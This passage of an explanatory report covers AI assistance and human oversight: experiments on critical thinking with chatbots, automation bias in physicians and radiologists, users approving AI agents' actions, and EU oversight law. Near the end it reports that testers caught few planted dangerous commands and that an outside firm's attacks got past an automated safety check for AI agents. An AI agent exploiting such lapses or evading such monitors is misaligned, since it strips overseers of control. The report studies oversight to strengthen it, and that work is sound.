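| | No AI | Standard chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Matched delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Share of essay copied from AI | n/a | 47% | 27% | 25% |

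People in the Engage-to-Unlock group put more effort into writing and copied less from the AI than people with the standard chatbot. They then judged the passages about five minutes faster, but not significantly more accurately. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. When Engage-to-Unlock participants did spot an error, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the standard chatbot group, but the advantage was not significant across all the flawed passages.

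Su and colleagues suggest that people who think about a topic early need less time to judge AI text about it later. This is less convincing because the group without AI had to do all the thinking themselves, yet took almost as long to judge the passages as people with the standard chatbot. The tutor may have mattered more than starting alone, since the standard chatbot group never had access to it.

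The comparison with the matched-delay group is also imperfect, because Su and colleagues recruited that group separately and a timer fault kept 14 of its 94 members from ever getting the standard chatbot. The experiment also did not test whether people accepted wrong claims from the chatbot while writing, because the passages came after the essay.

Su and colleagues found little sign of the uniformity that worries Sarkar. Essays written with AI help varied about as much in content as essays written without it, while 100 essays that the AI wrote alone were far more alike. But the standard chatbot did make people's essays more similar to the AI's own.

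### Will people accept the extra effort?

People often use AI to save time, so they may reject a tool that slows them down. One of Drosos's participants thought that provocations could put off someone doing a "quick and dirty job". Another was used to ignoring warning text and expected to ignore any provocation that didn't suggest an action. Some users of ArtBot wanted an authoritative interpretation of the artwork, and some users of Privy expected it to write the whole privacy review for them.

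Some evidence goes against this objection. Engage-to-Unlock participants reported more effort than people with the standard chatbot, but not significantly more frustration, and they took the same total time across the two tasks. Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had tried the assumptions step, the "what if" step and the plain "Proceed" button. Only two preferred no forcing step in their everyday tools.

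However, researchers paid all these people to take part. The Engage-to-Unlock group made up for its extra writing time only because everyone had to judge passages afterwards. A worker who sends off a report as soon as it is finished would just spend five more minutes on it. Su and colleagues also blocked copying between their website and other windows, to discourage participants from using a different chatbot. At work, someone who finds a tool annoying can often switch to another one.

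Reserving the extra steps for important tasks would probably help. Participants in Drosos and colleagues' study said they would pay more attention to provocations when awarding grants than when choosing films. But the tool would then have to identify important tasks, and a request to summarise a contract can look much like a request to summarise a newsletter. Employers could instead make the steps mandatory for certain kinds of work, especially where the law requires human oversight. People couldn't then switch the steps off, but they could still click through them without thinking.

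## What does this mean for people who must oversee more capable AI?

Lee and colleagues surveyed people who used chat tools for their own tasks. They did not study people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages. Human oversight means monitoring an AI system's work with the ability and authority to correct or stop it. Any conclusions about oversight drawn from the survey are therefore inferences.

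More direct evidence from later experiments suggests that people often miss errors when an AI system is usually right, so relying on one person's vigilance for oversight is risky. But better AI can still reduce harm overall, even if people check it less.

### The argument from the survey

The argument for worrying about oversight has four premises:

1. People oversee AI well only if they notice the need to check its work, want to check it, and are able to.
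2. Lee's participants met obstacles to all three.
3. People become more confident in AI as it gets better.
4. People who are more confident in AI scrutinise it less.

If these are all true, people will tend to check AI less as it improves.

The first premise is reasonable for someone working alone, but less true of an organisation, which can make checks compulsory so that they don't depend on anyone's motivation.

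Lee's participants described all three kinds of obstacle, but overseers may be better motivated. Eleven participants skipped critical thinking because they didn't consider it part of their job, but it is part of an overseer's job. Another 116 said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes. One double-checked documents about pharmacists' professional training because mistakes could lead to suspension.

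Overseers' ability to check the work is probably the bigger problem. More capable AI does work that fewer people can judge, and overseers who no longer do the work themselves may get out of practice, as Bainbridge warned. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people have limited time and mental capacity. When checking takes more than they have, they may accept the output without verifying it.

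Better AI probably makes people more confident in it, but a one-time survey could not show this. People also give better AI harder tasks. A lawyer who used to have AI proofread contracts and now has it draft them may doubt its work as much as before.

The survey's main correlation, between confidence and scrutiny, is across different people and tasks, so it may not hold as one person's confidence grows over several years. Even if people do check better AI less, more errors will not necessarily get through.

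### When less checking is acceptable

An invented example shows why. It assumes that people spread their checks evenly across the AI's outputs and catch every error they check.

| | Older AI | Better AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share of outputs checked | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 4 |
| Errors that pass | 40 | 16 |

The number of errors that go uncaught is outputs × error rate × (1 − share checked). With the better AI, this number falls from 40 to 16, even though the share of errors caught drops from 60% to 20%. Even if nobody checked the better AI, only 20 errors would go uncaught.

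This is a good trade if the remaining errors are minor and easy to undo, such as clumsy sentences in internal notes, but a bad one if they are much more serious. With the older AI, 2.5 times as many errors remain (40/16), so the total harm would increase if each error from the better AI did more than 2.5 times as much damage on average. It would also increase if people used the better AI for more than 2.5 times as much work of the same kind.

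Errors that are harder to see make the problem worse because checks may miss them. In the example, if checks on the better AI caught none of its errors, 20 would pass instead of 16. That increase is small, but it would matter a great deal if each error could cause a death.

Checking only a few outputs is also dangerous when the AI gets worse without warning. Suppose a faulty update brings the error rate back to 10%, and people still check only 20% of outputs. Then 80 errors get through in every 1,000 outputs, twice as many as with the older AI.

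### When professionals get wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors catch a language model's errors. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

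Physicians in the group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because the scores are averaged over all six cases, the drop on the three with flawed advice was probably about twice as large.

Everyone in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not make them immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

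*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. In that study, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice reduced their accuracy to below the baseline.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice they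 believe comes from AI, not how often a real product misleads them.

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared physicians' notes from consultations where patients had used a chatbot with notes from consultations where they hadn't. The researchers found no detectable difference and concluded that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. But they did not plant errors, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have caught them. The notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway.

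### Confidence in checking the answer

People may also become less sure that they can check AI's work. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months for *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Each survey included four maths problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. Participants who used ChatGPT on a problem rated whether its answer was correct and whether they could prove it.

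Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the most complex problems, people's confidence that the answer was right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. They were more confident that an answer was correct than that they could prove it, and their confidence that they could prove it fell on harder tasks.

In Lee's study, participants who were less confident in evaluating AI output were less likely to report critical thinking. If better AI makes people more confident in the tool and less confident in their ability to judge it, both changes would be associated with less critical thinking.

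The study is too small to establish this. Its three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and the people varied between waves. Hümmer and colleagues had no control group and ran no significance tests. Only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated its answer, so the gap between belief and accuracy may partly reflect who answered each question. People usually do worse on harder problems, with or without AI.

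### How people supervise agents

Programmers already supervise AI agents every day. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

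Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people catch, because someone who approves each action can reject a bad one without interrupting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), while 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

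Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Interventions may have fallen because people scrutinized a better AI less, or because they had fewer mistakes to correct.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove over-reliance. Anthropic tested for over-reliance more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers and replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it.

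The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks more like habit or fatigue than growing confidence in AI. If so, people may stop paying attention even to a system they don't particularly trust.

The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it used the data to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. Still, 13.6% is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

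Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections probably reflect preferences rather than errors, but the difference suggests that users pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

Oversight may also weaken as AI becomes more capable, even if people stay attentive. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how this could happen.

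### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness is a modest requirement. The physicians in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. An employer could meet the requirement with a warning and a training course without finding out whether its overseers catch errors. Planting errors, as Anthropic did, would be a better test.

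The requirements do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Can human checking make results worse?

Some researchers argue that people should correct AI less, at least where it outperforms them. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes one such argument, made in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people and AI improved results where people did better than AI, but did worse than AI alone where AI did better than people.

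An overseer can make results worse even while catching many errors. Suppose an AI gets 980 of 1,000 cases right. If an overseer fixes half of the 20 errors but also overturns 2% of the correct answers, the overseer corrects 10 cases and spoils about 20.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access apparently missed much of the benefit the model could offer, which is closer to under-reliance than over-reliance.

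The general claim is less certain than the meta-analysis suggests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that most of the 106 experiments predate today's language models, that many used simple systems, and that their results varied widely. Emanuel and co-authors acknowledge that most of their medical evidence comes from simulated cases. One co-author, Vinod Khosla, has investments in OpenAI and the health company Curai, which another co-author, Neal Khosla, runs.

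How people work with AI also matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from AI when they have AI training or a workflow designed for collaboration.

Even if AI is more accurate on average, someone has to establish in which cases it is more accurate and notice when that changes. Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. An overseer who needlessly stops an agent from deleting a database wastes a few minutes, while one who wrongly lets it go ahead could lose years of work. Keeping a person who lowers average accuracy can make sense if they prevent a few disasters, but the experiments above give little reason to assume they will.

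### Oversight without constant vigilance

The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "oversight" to include auditing models before release and investigating incidents afterwards, so oversight doesn't have to mean one person watching every action.

One alternative is sampling, where a reviewer could check 200 random outputs carefully instead of glancing at all 1,000. With a 2% error rate, they would expect to find about four errors. If a faulty update raised the rate to 10%, they would expect about 20 and would very probably notice the change, provided someone kept count of the errors. But sampling is bad at finding rare, catastrophic errors. If one output in 1,000 contained such an error, a random sample of 200 from a large number of outputs would miss them all about 82% of the time.

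An organisation can have a second person review the work. This helps most if the reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, because otherwise the same wrong suggestion can mislead both people. The organisation also needs to make clear who is responsible for checking what, or each person may assume that the other has checked.

AI can do some of the checking too. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. Combining the two would have blocked hardly any more than the automated check alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. That is about 5%, well below their overall rate, which suggests that the commands the automated check missed were also harder for people to spot.

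An automated check can fail in ways its developers did not anticipate. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety problems, designed attacks to get past Anthropic's check. The check missed 12% of them at first, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Someone therefore has to test such checks, preferably someone independent of the company that sells them.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. They may do this better if an automated check handles the routine requests, because they would have fewer decisions to make. But they would also see dangerous commands less often, and Anthropic's experiment did not test how well people catch them under those conditions.
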